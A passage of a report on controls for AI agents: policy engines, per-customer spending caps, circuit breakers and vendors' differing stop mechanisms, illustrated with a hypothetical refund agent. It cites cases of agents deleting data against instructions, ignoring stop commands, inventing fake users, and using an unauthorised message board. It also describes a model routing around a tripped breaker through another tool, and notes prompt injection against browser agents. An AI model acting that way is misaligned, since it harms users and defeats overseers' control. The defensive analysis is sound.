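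The loss in task success from strict rules varies much more between settings than between these two guards. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to translate written policies into fixed rules, which an ordinary program then enforces. On AgentDojo, the rules reduced the agent's success by 5 percentage points on travel tasks and 8.3 on banking tasks, neither of which was statistically significant, but by 76 points on Slack messaging tasks. The travel result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because one compiled rule was weaker than the clause it came from. A company could predict little about the method's effect on its messaging agent from the travel result alone.

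*NOMOS* also tests a risk of letting a model write the rules. The model's translations contained defects, which a separate program checked for before the rules took effect. When the researchers removed one of these checks, attacks succeeded in 2.1% to 14.3% of attack trials, depending on the set of tasks. The finding matters for AgentCore, which can convert rules that users write in English into Cedar. AWS tells users that the English must be clear and unambiguous.

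Blocking doesn't always reduce an agent's success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks before execution improved both safety and task completion on a benchmark whose tools accept actions that the policy forbids. On that benchmark, an agent could make a forbidden change without getting an error message and then be unable to complete the task. If the refund agent tries to close the wrong customer's order, for example, a block gives it a chance to find the right one. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own gates on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work.

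Nobody can yet rank these products from published results, because researchers measure different things. *ActPlane* (2026) notes that some benchmarks count correct verdicts on individual calls, while others measure how far a guard reduces successful attacks. It adds a measure that also counts whether the agent recovers after a block, with a language model doing the grading. For the refund agent, the evidence favours fixed rules for amounts, recipients and counts, and a judge for questions of meaning, such as whether an email reveals private information. The shop would still have to test both on its own tickets.

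### Microsoft's toolkit as a full implementation

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit shows how much a working product includes besides the rules. Developers can write rules in the toolkit's own format, in Rego or in Cedar, and can start from templates for purposes such as data protection. The toolkit checks that the rules are well formed, tracks their versions and detects conflicts between them. It can run them in strict, permissive or audit mode. Each entry in its audit log is cryptographically linked to the one before, so altering an entry later breaks the chain. Its circuit breakers and kill switches are separate components.

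Even within this toolkit, "the policy engine" could refer to several pieces of software. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026) reports more than ten implementations in three programming languages, including a "contextual" engine and a "semantic" one. A customer who asks for the toolkit's policy engine would have to specify which one.

The same document reports Microsoft's own measurements, a median of 0.011 milliseconds to evaluate one rule and 0.103 milliseconds for the full enforcement path. If these hold in practice, the refund shop would not notice the delay, since a payment takes far longer.

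The claims of compliance need more caution. Microsoft assessed the toolkit against NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks and found that it fully addresses 12 of 19 items and partially addresses the other seven. Microsoft states that this is an internal self-assessment, not a certification or third-party audit. To count as fully addressed, an item needs production-ready code with tests and documentation, which shows that a feature exists but not that a customer's rules would stop a harmful action. Microsoft also discloses some limits. For example, the toolkit finds personal data only by matching text patterns, so a shop that relied on it to keep customers' details out of emails could miss a mention of a customer's illness.

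### Agent, server or owner

Engines need someone to decide which calls deserve which scrutiny. Surapani and colleagues distinguish three designs by who mediates the decision, and match them to the consequences of the action:

| Design | How it works | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-mediated | The agent carries a token that grants it limited access, and presents it to the tool | Low risk, such as simple reads, with logging |
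| Server-mediated | The tool's server or gateway checks both the agent and the user at each call | Medium-risk operations |
| Owner-mediated | The person or policy with authority over the resource approves at the moment of use | High risk, such as payments, deletions and external messages |

At the shop, the agent could look up an order with a narrow read-only token. Before letting it change a delivery address, the order system would check whether this agent may do so for this customer. The manager would have to give fresh approval for a refund.

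An agent that holds its own authority is easy to run but also easy to exploit, because anyone who manipulates the model can use that authority. A server that checks each call can block it even if someone has manipulated the model, and an owner can consider information unavailable to any server.

But the scheme assigns classes by type of action, and every refund is a payment, so a €5 refund belongs in the same class as one of €6,000. If the manager must approve all 600 of the agent's refunds each day, the manager is back to spending five hours a day clicking. Under Surapani and colleagues' definition of owner mediation, a policy can stand in for a human, so the manager could approve a €200 cap once and let the gateway enforce it. The high-risk design would then look much like the medium-risk one, and two shops could both claim to follow the scheme while only one of them asks a person to approve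 refunds.

The server-mediated design also needs the user's identity to check their authority, and current products may not pass it on. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock Agents and found that every call goes through a permission check, but that the credential identifies the agent's role and not the user it is acting for. The review proposes its assignment of designs to risk levels as a "useful pattern" and doesn't test it in a running system.

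### Five permitted refunds

Suppose a customer files five tickets in one day, each asking for €180. The cap of €200 applies to each refund separately, so all five pass and the shop pays €900. The engine has made no mistake under its rule. A second rule could limit refunds to €500 per customer per day:

| Refund of €180 | Cap of €200 per refund | Total paid | With a daily cap of €500 as well | Total paid |
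|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | €180 | Allow | €180 |
| 2 | Allow | €360 | Allow | €360 |
| 3 | Allow | €540 | Deny | €360 |
| 4 | Allow | €720 | Deny | €360 |
| 5 | Allow | €900 | Deny | €360 |

Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that this gap is general. Users authorise a task in ordinary language, software permits individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A record could show 47 approvals without indicating the outcome they were leading to.

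Huang's cases support the argument unevenly. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted 1,206 records of executives from an investor's database and invented 4,000 fake users, although the investor had written his constraints in capital letters. In another, a researcher at Meta told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them in bulk and ignored her stop commands until she ended the process herself. A limit on deletions per hour might have contained the damage in both cases, but a simpler rule outside the model, forbidding deletion without approval, would also have helped the Meta researcher. Huang reports that the agent's memory system had dropped her instruction, which can't happen to a rule held in a policy engine. In a third case, Amazon's coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment and caused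 a 13-hour outage. A ban on deleting that environment would probably have prevented this by blocking a single operation.

Some harmful outcomes therefore come from a missing rule about one action, and others, like the €900, need a rule about several.

### Rules over sequences and totals

A rule about totals needs a counter. Ray writes such a limit as

spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*,

where *k* is the recipient, *w* the day, *v* the proposed payment and *c* the cap. Before each payment, the gate adds *v* to what the recipient has already received that day and blocks the payment if the sum exceeds *c*. For the third refund, 360 + 180 = 540, which is more than 500. Ray proves that a fixed gate can enforce this kind of rule exactly, without blocking any sequence that complies with it, provided the counter and clock are trustworthy.

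AWS's Dogwood can express running totals, call counts, and the sequence in which events must occur. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that permits a transfer only to an account the agent looked up in the previous hour. The shop could use the same technique to require that a refund match the price returned by an earlier order lookup. That would stop both the €6,000 error and the €199 refund for a €60 kettle, neither of which depends on a running total.

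A rule that caps a total can easily fail when calls overlap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of an agent that sends three transfers of $2,000 at once under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the engine checks. A rule that adds up requests differs by one word and denies the third. But when requests are counted, a refund that the engine allows and the payment service rejects still uses up part of the customer's limit.

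A more serious weakness for the shop is that AgentCore's totals cover only a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset the count by starting a new session, so the limit won't stop a determined caller. The limit can also fail by accident if the shop's harness opens a new session for each ticket, which is a natural way to build it. Each of the five tickets then has its own total, and the customer still gets €900. Changing a Dogwood rule also ends the open sessions, and the new ones start with an empty history, so if a manager tightened the daily cap at noon, every customer would get a new allowance for the afternoon.

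Memory also requires the engine to store events, and evaluation can take longer as the log grows. The log needs protection because it holds sensitive data and a false entry or timestamp can change a decision. AgentCore allows 25 history-based rules per engine and looks back at most 24 hours, so these rules would miss a customer who claims €180 every other day. Automated tools can analyse a set of Cedar rules mathematically, but they can't analyse Dogwood's conditions about history, so companies lose a safeguard. InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language for this reason. The freely available version of the Dogwood interpreter is for testing, not production, although AgentCore itself supports Dogwood.

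Even a gate that remembers everything the agent has done can't enforce some rules. Ray shows that no gate of this kind can guarantee that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The gate can't reverse a payment once it has gone out, and blocking the payment in advance would also stop an agent that was going to confirm it. The shop could enforce "no refund without an order lookup first", but not "every refund leads to an email". AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen, but such a rule could at best alert someone to the missing email.

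Information is harder to total than money because it has no obvious unit to add up. An agent allowed to read a customer's calendar, location and messages might infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits this kind of accumulation according to the purpose of the task.

Even when the limit is on money, the shop has to choose which refunds to add together. A cap per customer would not stop a fraudster with five accounts from claiming €180 on each. A daily cap on the shop's total refunds would limit that loss, but once it was reached, honest customers would go without their refunds too.

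## Circuit breakers: automatic halts when a threshold is crossed

A daily cap on the shop's total refunds is close to a circuit breaker, but a policy engine enforcing the cap checks each call separately. With €100 left under the cap, it would deny a refund of €180 and allow one of €20 a second later. A tripped breaker blocks every refund, including legitimate ones, until something resets it. Unlike a stop button, it also works when no operator has noticed the problem.

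### Four meanings of the name

In software, a circuit breaker protects one program from the failure of another. If a shop's website keeps calling a payment service that has stopped answering, the waiting requests use up memory and connections, and the website may fail too. A circuit breaker sits in front of the service and, after a certain number of failures, rejects further calls without passing them on. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the technique.

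In financial markets, a circuit breaker suspends trading for everyone. US markets can halt when the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government page for investors. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and in extreme cases the markets close early. The equity, options and futures markets all use these thresholds, according to a JD Supra summary prompted by the halts of 9 March 2020. Anyone with the index figures can therefore work out whether trading should have halted.

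Machine-learning researchers use the name "circuit breakers" for a training method that Zou and colleagues published in 2024. The method disrupts a model's internal representations (patterns of activity inside the network) when these would lead to harmful output. It doesn't count events over time, and it has no tripped state to reset. It would probably do little to prevent a wrong refund, because a request to pay a customer €50 isn't harmful in itself. The name has since been applied to agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite Zou's work when they suggest that individual agents could have their own circuit breakers, alongside breakers for a whole market of agents. A customer who reads that an agent "has circuit breakers" can't tell whether its model was trained differently or whether someone added a counter that can block its tool calls.

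China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document from the standards committee TC260, treats circuit breakers as an emergency measure. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework suggests them, along with one-click control, for "extreme situations" in which people might lose control of an AI system. Unlike a circuit breaker in the engineering sense, which trips automatically, one-click control needs a person to trigger it. Commentators don't always distinguish the two. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, for example, simply lists "kill switches" among the framework's technical measures.

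### Closed, open and half-open

The software pattern is a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules. The states' names come from electricity, where current flows only through a closed circuit, so "the breaker is open" means that no calls are getting through.

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes a breaker with three states. In the closed state, calls pass to the service and the breaker counts recent failures. If the count exceeds a threshold within a given period, the breaker opens and starts a timer, and every call fails immediately. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a limited number of trial calls through. If enough of them succeed, it closes and resets its failure count, but a single failure reopens it and restarts the timer. The trial stage keeps a recovering service from being flooded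 with requests.

Whoever configures a breaker has to choose the quantity it measures, the measurement window, the threshold, the cool-down before a trial, and who or what may reset it. The defaults in ready-made software differ widely. Apache Camel's *Resilience4j Configuration* lists those for Resilience4j, a common Java library, and Helidon's *CircuitBreaker (faulttolerance) Configuration* lists those for a competing library. The Resilience4j cool-down below comes from an older version of that library's own manual.

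| | Sample code in *Circuit Breaker* | Resilience4j | Helidon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips at | 5 time-outs in a row | 50% of calls failing | 60% of calls failing |
| Cool-down | 0.1 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Trial calls | 1 | 10 | 1 success is enough |

With these defaults, a payment service that fails on 55% of calls would trip the Resilience4j breaker but not Helidon's. The window over which a breaker measures failures can matter just as much. Apache Camel's documentation gives a default window size of 100, which means the last 100 calls or the last 100 seconds, depending on another setting. The two are the same for an agent that makes one call a second, but if an agent makes 200 calls a day, 100 calls cover half a day, and an error from the morning still counts in the afternoon.

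Developers also have to decide which errors count as failures. *Circuit Breaker* advises that some errors are a normal part of business and shouldn't trip the breaker. At the shop, a refund to an expired card would be one such error. The article also suggests separate thresholds for different types of error, such as ten time-outs but only three failed connections.

### What an agent's breaker can measure

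Agents can fail even when every service they call is working, so their breakers need to measure more than service errors. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a scheme for governing companies' agents, uses the gateway rather than the prompt to enforce ceilings on cost, running time and tokens (the units of text by which AI companies bill). But a cost ceiling usually limits what the shop pays for the model, not what the agent pays to customers, so it would usually miss a wrong refund, which uses no more tokens than a correct one.

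A platform can easily measure call rate without judging whether each call was right. Anomaly scores are an attempt to make that judgement. Telukunta and colleagues list several signals that a platform could collect at each step, including the number of rule violations the agent has attempted and the distance between its current plan and its stated goal. They concede that all of these signals are noisy. They recommend combining them into an estimate with a stated uncertainty, and sending more work to human review when that uncertainty is high.

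The cruder "agent circuit breaker" kills and quarantines the agent as soon as monitoring detects a breach of an invariant, a condition that must always hold. A single breach is enough to trip it, and it has no half-open state to test recovery. Even among controls for agents, then, "circuit breaker" can mean either a design that expects recovery and tests for it or one that treats the agent as compromised.

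The same framework has a more gradual mechanism, borrowed from the engineers who keep large websites running. The company sets a target share of correct decisions, called a service-level objective (SLO), and derives an error budget from it:

*B* = (1 − SLO) × *N*,

where *N* is the number of decisions. If the shop wants 99.5% of 6,000 monthly refunds to be correct, it can afford 30 errors. As the agent uses up the budget, it loses autonomy and more of its refunds go to the manager. AWS recommends something similar, according to Bengio and colleagues, who describe its guidance as calling for systems that automatically reduce their autonomy when security events occur. The weakness of the error budget is that somebody has to recognise the errors. If the shop discovers wrong refunds only when it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month, the budget will look untouched until then.

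### One fault, three breakers

Suppose it is the quiet season, when the refund agent issues about 200 refunds a day instead of 600. One morning, a faulty update makes it refund €50 to customers who are owed nothing, at a rate of 60 refunds a minute. The payment service accepts every request and confirms every payment. The shop could have any of three breakers in place:

| Quantity | Threshold | Time to trip | Wrongly paid by then |
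|---|---|---|---|
| Service errors | Half of the last 100 calls fail | Never | €3,000 a minute, until somebody notices |
| Money refunded | €2,000 within ten minutes | 40 seconds | €2,000 |
| Number of refunds | 600 in a day, three times the normal number | 10 minutes | €30,000 |

The error breaker never trips because none of the errors it counts has occurred. It is also the textbook version. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* uses an example much like the shop, in which an order service calls a payment service and the breaker opens after too many time-outs. That design protects the shop when the payment service is down. Microsoft warns that the pattern is no substitute for handling errors in an application's business logic, and a refund to the wrong person is such an error.

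The other two breakers both stop the agent, but the one that trips at 600 refunds lets the shop lose fifteen times as much as the one that trips at €2,000. At one €50 refund a second, the agent reaches €2,000 after 40 seconds. It takes ten minutes to reach 600 refunds, by which time the shop has lost €30,000. If the agent had already issued 150 valid refunds that day, the count breaker would trip after seven and a half minutes, with €22,500 lost.

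A threshold in euros also limits the loss more reliably, because the loss before the trip is roughly

*L* = *T* + *rd*,

where *T* is the threshold, *r* the rate at which money leaves and *d* the delay before the breaker registers a payment and blocks the next one. If *d* is close to zero, the shop loses about €2,000 however large each refund is, provided the breaker adds up refunds before sending them. A threshold on the number of refunds gives no such assurance. If the same fault produced refunds of €6,000, the count would allow 600 of them, or €3.6 million.

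The delay can easily undo this advantage. A breaker that takes its totals from a report refreshed every five minutes would let €15,000 go out if the fault began just after a refresh. Running several copies of the agent causes a similar problem, since if ten copies each keep their own total, the shop can lose €20,000 before all the breakers have tripped. Microsoft notes that many instances of a program can share one breaker, but the developer must then keep the shared counter from slowing every call.

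The count's one advantage over the threshold in euros is that it can catch a slow fault. If the faulty agent issues only three wrong refunds a minute, it pays out €1,500 in any ten minutes, and the spending breaker never trips. With only that breaker, the shop would lose €216,000 over 24 hours. The daily count stops the agent after 200 minutes, at €30,000. The shop needs both a short window for sudden faults and a long window for slow ones, but it could replace the count with a second spending threshold for the whole day.

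### Who resets the breaker

The half-open state suits a service that is down and may recover by itself, because a trial call tests whether the service works again. After the faulty update, a trial refund would succeed like all the others, since the payment service was never the problem. The breaker would close and the wrong refunds would resume. With a cool-down of 60 seconds and a count that restarts from zero, the log would show the breaker tripping correctly 36 times an hour. The agent would still pay out €2,000 every 100 seconds, or €72,000 an hour, compared with €180,000 an hour without a breaker.

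For this reason, only a person who has found out why a spending breaker tripped should have the authority to reset it. The software pattern allows for this. AWS and Microsoft both say administrators should be able to force a breaker open or closed, and the sample code in *Circuit Breaker* begins with a version that must be reset from outside, like the breaker in a house. Manual resets cause delays, however. If the breaker trips at 2 a.m. and the manager arrives at 8, honest customers wait six hours.

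Microsoft suggests that an open breaker can record the requests it rejects and replay them once the service is available, so that customers don't have to ask again after an outage. After the faulty update, however, replaying the requests would send every wrong refund the breaker had blocked. The shop would have to sort the recorded requests before releasing any of them.

When an open breaker returns an error, an ordinary program does what its code prescribes, and Microsoft tells developers to make their retry code give up when a breaker signals a lasting fault. A language model may look for another way to finish the task. If the refund tool returns an error, the agent might offer the customer store credit through a tool the breaker doesn't cover. Telukunta and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a model's record of refusals and failed attempts builds up in its context and leads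 to a storm of retries. They recommend trimming that record. The shop could reduce both problems by having one breaker cover every tool that can give away money, and by ending the agent's current task when that breaker trips.

### False trips and missed faults

A breaker measures a quantity that usually accompanies harm, not the harm itself. If the shop recalls a €50 toaster and 40 owners claim refunds within ten minutes, the spending breaker halts payments that the shop owes. When the busy season brings 600 refunds a day, the daily-count breaker trips every evening. A competitor who knows the threshold could also file enough claims to trip the breaker.

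Even a good detector produces mostly false trips if real faults are rare. Suppose an anomaly monitor checks the agent every ten minutes, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each time. It would wrongly halt the agent about 53 times a year. If the agent has one real fault a year, about 98% of the trips are false. Staff who have dealt with 50 false trips may reset the next one without looking, for the same reason that users tire of approval prompts.

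Raising the threshold reduces false trips but misses more faults. Financial markets offer a public example of this trade-off. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, market-wide breakers had existed since October 1988 but did not halt trading in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices. Regulators later lowered the thresholds to their present levels. They also stopped relying on a single measure of the whole market. According to the *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US markets regulator, a trial of breakers for individual shares dates from June 2010, and a replacement was approved in May 2012.

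The replacement prevents trades outside a band around the recent price. The band is 5% for large companies' shares, measured over the previous five minutes, and 10% for most others. WatersTechnology reports that both bands double at the opening and close of trading. A shop could likewise widen its thresholds after a recall or a public holiday, when it expects more refunds. It could also follow the regulators in adding narrower breakers, for instance one per product, so that refunds for a recalled toaster don't hold up refunds for kettles. Microsoft similarly warns that if a service has several independent parts, a breaker that combines their errors may block the healthy parts along with the faulty one.

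Thresholds can also adjust automatically. Microsoft says that machine learning can tune a breaker to live traffic and past failures, making it more resilient and efficient. With refunds, however, a fraudster could exploit this by raising the volume of claims a little each week until the breaker treated it as normal. Testing would also be harder, because a breaker that trips at €2,000 in March might correctly trip only at €3,500 in April. If the shop wants an adaptive threshold, it can keep a fixed upper limit that the software can't change.

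### Halting midway

A breaker trips at an unplanned moment, often in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent has to mark an order as refunded, send the refund request, and then email the customer. If the breaker halts the agent after the first step, the order record is wrong and the customer gets neither the refund nor an email. If it blocks only the payment tool, the agent may still email the customer about a refund that was never sent.

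The shop can have the breaker act between tickets instead of between calls. The agent then finishes its current ticket and the records stay consistent, but in this example each running copy of the agent may issue at most one more wrong refund of €50. That loss is acceptable at €50 but not at €6,000, so above a certain sum the shop may want to stop payments at once and accept inconsistent records. As a compromise for payments, *Circuit Breaker* suggests placing a blocked card authorisation in a queue for later. For the refund agent, a person would then have to check the queue.

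None of this recovers the first €2,000, and a breaker only limits how many customers the shop has to ask to return money. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the execution environment, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, responsible for halting an agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects.

### Halts across many agents

A breaker on one agent can miss harm that builds up across a group. Telukunta and colleagues describe an invented but plausible case in a company's IT department. One agent mistakes a harmless login irregularity for a stolen password and records this in memory shared with other agents, which then lock accounts and isolate computers throughout the company. Staff receive thousands of tickets that each look reasonable, while the dashboards show every agent as healthy. No breaker on a single agent's errors would halt this, but one on the company's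 total rate of lockouts could.

Telukunta and colleagues express the danger as a number *k*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. They want it below 1 even under the heaviest load. One initial failure then leads on average to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

failures. That is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9, and at 1 or above the sum has no limit except the size of the fleet. Their remedy is to divide the agents into cells and put breakers between the cells, at the points where an analysis of the connections suggests that failures would spread. A cascade can then still ruin a cell but should go no further. They examined 22 existing tools and found none that fully covers the risks arising between agents, though this depends on their own definition of coverage.

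Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply circuit breakers to a whole market of agents. They consider a future in which many agents of limited ability trade services, and general intelligence emerges from the group before any single agent has it. They propose confining these agents to a sandboxed market with its own rules. Its circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group capturing an unusual share of resources, or a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools.

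The market's response would have tiers. At the lowest tier, it would automatically raise transaction costs or limit the call rate for particular agents or sub-markets. At the highest, it would pause all non-essential activity by every agent. Each halt would trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full operation would resume only after somebody had classified the problem and, where necessary, contained it, rather than automatically. Separate emergency controls could switch off whole classes of tools, such as those agents use to modify themselves.

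Tiers have a clear advantage over a single switch because a false trip at the lowest tier only slows a few agents. The operator can therefore set a sensitive threshold there and reserve the full pause for stronger evidence. The top tier is more difficult because someone has to decide beforehand which activity is essential and should be exempt, and every owner will have reasons to claim that theirs is. A hospital's agents have a better case than the refund shop's, but a pause that exempts too many agents may not contain the cascade.

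The proposal also assumes that an operator can measure the whole market and act on every agent in it. Tomašev and colleagues require a registered identity for each agent and tracking of any work it delegates, so that a halt reaches that work too. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. A breaker that counted transactions on approved channels would not have detected those messages. Fixed limits, such as the caps on delegation that production harnesses already have, need no detection, but they restrict healthy and faulty groups of agents equally. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic's framework for managed agents also caps how many agents can run at once in a session.

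Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds for their breakers and report no trial of them in that part of the paper. The three empirical studies in *The CASE Framework* cover recorded failures, available tools and companies' practices, but do not measure how fast or how reliably a breaker trips. A buyer comparing two products would have to plant the same faults in both, then record the share each one catches and the loss before it trips. The buyer could count false trips over a month of ordinary traffic. All three figures would be necessary because a vendor can improve any one by changing the threshold.

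## Why companies build these controls differently

A buyer who planted the same faults in two products would learn that their controls differ, but not why. If the controls differ because the products do different things, a common rule could make some products less safe. If they differ because companies acted out of habit or haste, companies would lose little by aligning them. Some controls may also appear to differ only because the documentation is incomplete.

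### Different or merely undocumented

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of agents on the market. It records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers relied on public documents, websites, demos and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved.

Eight of the 45 entries for each agent cover safety, evaluation and social impact. Across all the agents, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries, or 56%. The autonomy levels below run from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user only observes.

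| Product type | Agents | Usual autonomy level | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 3 to 5 once deployed | 66% |

So the agents that run with the least supervision are in the categories with the most missing information. Individual products differ even more. Anthropic's Claude Code had public information for all eight entries, while the products of Moonshot AI and Manus had information for one entry each.

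Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others run autonomously and have no documented one: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. But Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they find no public information, and "None" only when they have confirmed that a feature is absent. The four may have stops that their makers haven't described, so 20 is a minimum. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

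IBM's watsonx platform is one of the four with no described stop, but the missing description is weak evidence that it lacks one. Khan and colleagues, who proposed the "containment ladder", work at IBM, and other IBM developers have told interviewers about approval prompts and time-outs in their own agents. This doesn't establish that watsonx has a stop, so a buyer would have to ask IBM or try stopping an agent on the platform.

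Documented differences are better evidence of real variation. On some enterprise platforms, an operator's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Command-line coding agents ask for approval before they edit files or run commands, whereas the browser agents that ask for approval do so only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gave users no way to intervene once a task had started.

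An earlier survey, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found that developers disclosed plenty about what their agents could do but little about managing risk. The two surveys chose their agents by different criteria, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

### Several companies share one agent

A company can build controls only into the parts of the system that it runs. OpenAI supplies the model and the harness for ChatGPT Agent and hosts the virtual computer it works on. HubSpot runs the software behind its Breeze agents but relies on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business that deploys it, neither of which can fully see the other's contribution. No company in the index has much control over how its agent interacts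 with outside tools.

OpenAI's products suggest that this division matters. OpenAI requires ChatGPT Agent to get the user's approval for sensitive operations such as checkout. AgentKit, which businesses use to build their own agents, belongs to a group of platforms that generally offer guardrails as optional modules, leaving customers to decide whether to use them.

A control can also weaken as it passes from one company to the next. Breeze requires approval for actions by default when a customer creates an agent, but an agent that starts automatically can act in the background without approval. If the refund shop built its agent on a platform like this and set it to run on every new ticket, the shop might remove the approval step without noticing.

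In January, NIST, the US standards institute, published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which gave companies a chance to say who should do what to secure AI agents. In its response, Anthropic (2026) gives model developers the job of making models more resistant to attack. It expects deployers to draw on established practices, including sandboxes, limited access, monitoring, checks on inputs and outputs, and audit logs. How much of this a deployer needs depends on what the agent can reach. In its own products, Anthropic takes on some controls itself, such as approval of the agent's plan and configurable tool permissions.

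Other respondents emphasised different controls. According to the Singapore Consensus companion report, AWS offered its access-management service as an example of limiting what an agent may do, and Google proposed running agents inside protected hardware that keeps data encrypted even during processing. Consensys, the company behind the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, wants limits in the wallet and in the layer that executes transactions. In *AI agents are handling real money*, the company asks NIST to distinguish agents that hold a wallet's keys without restriction from agents whose authority has set limits and can be revoked by the owner.

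These companies tend to recommend controls in the layer they sell. The reason could be self-interest or, equally, expertise, since a company knows its own layer best. Either way, the shop would get good advice about each layer but still have to work out which company checks that a refund matches the price of the goods.

### Habits from older fields

Engineers often adapt a control they already know. Okta, which manages identities, has a kill switch that disables credentials, while MuleSoft, which connects programs, has one that blocks a connection. The circuit breaker came from engineers who protect one service from the failure of another, which may be why its textbook form counts errors but doesn't detect wrong payments. These controls clearly resemble their makers' other work, but no study has tested whether a vendor's background determines its design.

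Interviews provide more direct evidence that developers borrow from earlier work. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM. Nine said agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or clear responsibilities, so they relied on their own judgement and experience with other kinds of AI. Fourteen borrowed general software practices such as backups, monitoring and code review.

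Borrowed methods come with assumptions about what can go wrong. Anthropic points out that NIST's guide to responding to security incidents gives seven examples, each of which begins with "an attacker". It contrasts them with an agent that is told to delete all emails from the last month and from a specific person. The user means the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes those that fit either. Nobody has broken in, and the agent has used only the access it was given. If the refund agent uses valid credentials to overpay customers, an alarm designed to catch intruders will not go off, but a spending breaker will trip. A security team and a finance team carefully monitoring the same agent could therefore disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

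*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports widespread agreement among respondents to NIST that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Companies that agree on this can still adapt the principles in different ways.

### Products that do different kinds of damage

Some variation is sensible. Anthropic argues that chat assistants, browsing agents, coding agents and systems of several agents need different controls. A coding assistant in a sandbox needs less protection than an agent that can change a company's live systems. The approval prompts in the index vary partly for this reason, since a browser agent that asked for approval before every click would be useless.

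The IBM interviews show how a control that helps one product can damage another. Several developers mask sensitive information in their agents' output. One whose agent handles bank transactions said customers may need to see details such as a transaction ID, so hiding every such detail would defeat the agent's purpose. Another designed an agent so that users could undo whatever it did, but he and a colleague acknowledged that some actions can't be undone. The refund shop has this problem because it can't take back a payment as easily as a programmer can restore a file.

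Differences in harm can't explain all the variation in controls. Comet and Opera's Neon are both browser agents, and security researchers have found similar weaknesses to prompt injection in both, where an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. Yet Neon offered a mode in which users could watch critical actions live, while Comet worked by itself until it had finished. Both agents are exposed to the same hostile web pages, so the reason for this difference probably lies with the companies.

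*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out Perplexity's views for NIST, drawing on experience with agents that serve millions of users and thousands of enterprises. Perplexity also warned NIST about approval fatigue, which may be one reason to build a browser with few prompts. But a company can limit prompts and still provide a pause button.

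### What developers give up for a control

Lee and colleagues' interviews are the closest look at how developers choose controls. The 35 interviewees came from different product teams, most often in customer support, IT and corporate services. Each ranked five risks they had rated as relevant to their team's product. They then each drew a "bow-tie" diagram for one risk their team had tried to reduce, with causes and preventive controls on one side and consequences and protective controls on the other. For the refund shop, the risk in the middle might be a wrong payment, with an approval gate on the causes side and a spending breaker on the consequences side.

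Developers gave priority to risks that threatened the success of the product. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether it would put users off, 12 how badly the product could fail in use, and 11 whether it could break a regulation. Developers also considered how hard a risk would be to reduce, and some ranked a risk higher when nobody yet knew how to deal with it and lower when the remedy looked easy.

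Their remedies varied widely. Fifteen made the agent more predictable, for instance by replacing free choice with a fixed workflow. Fourteen added a check on its results, nine restricted its access to data and tools, seven had a person confirm or revise its actions, and three set time-outs. These figures don't measure how common each control is at IBM, since each diagram covered only one risk. But they show that teams chose quite different controls even within one company that had an internal AI ethics board and company-wide governance tools, so rivalry between companies can't be the whole explanation.

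Most developers said that controls had a price:

| What a control cost | Developers who mentioned it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
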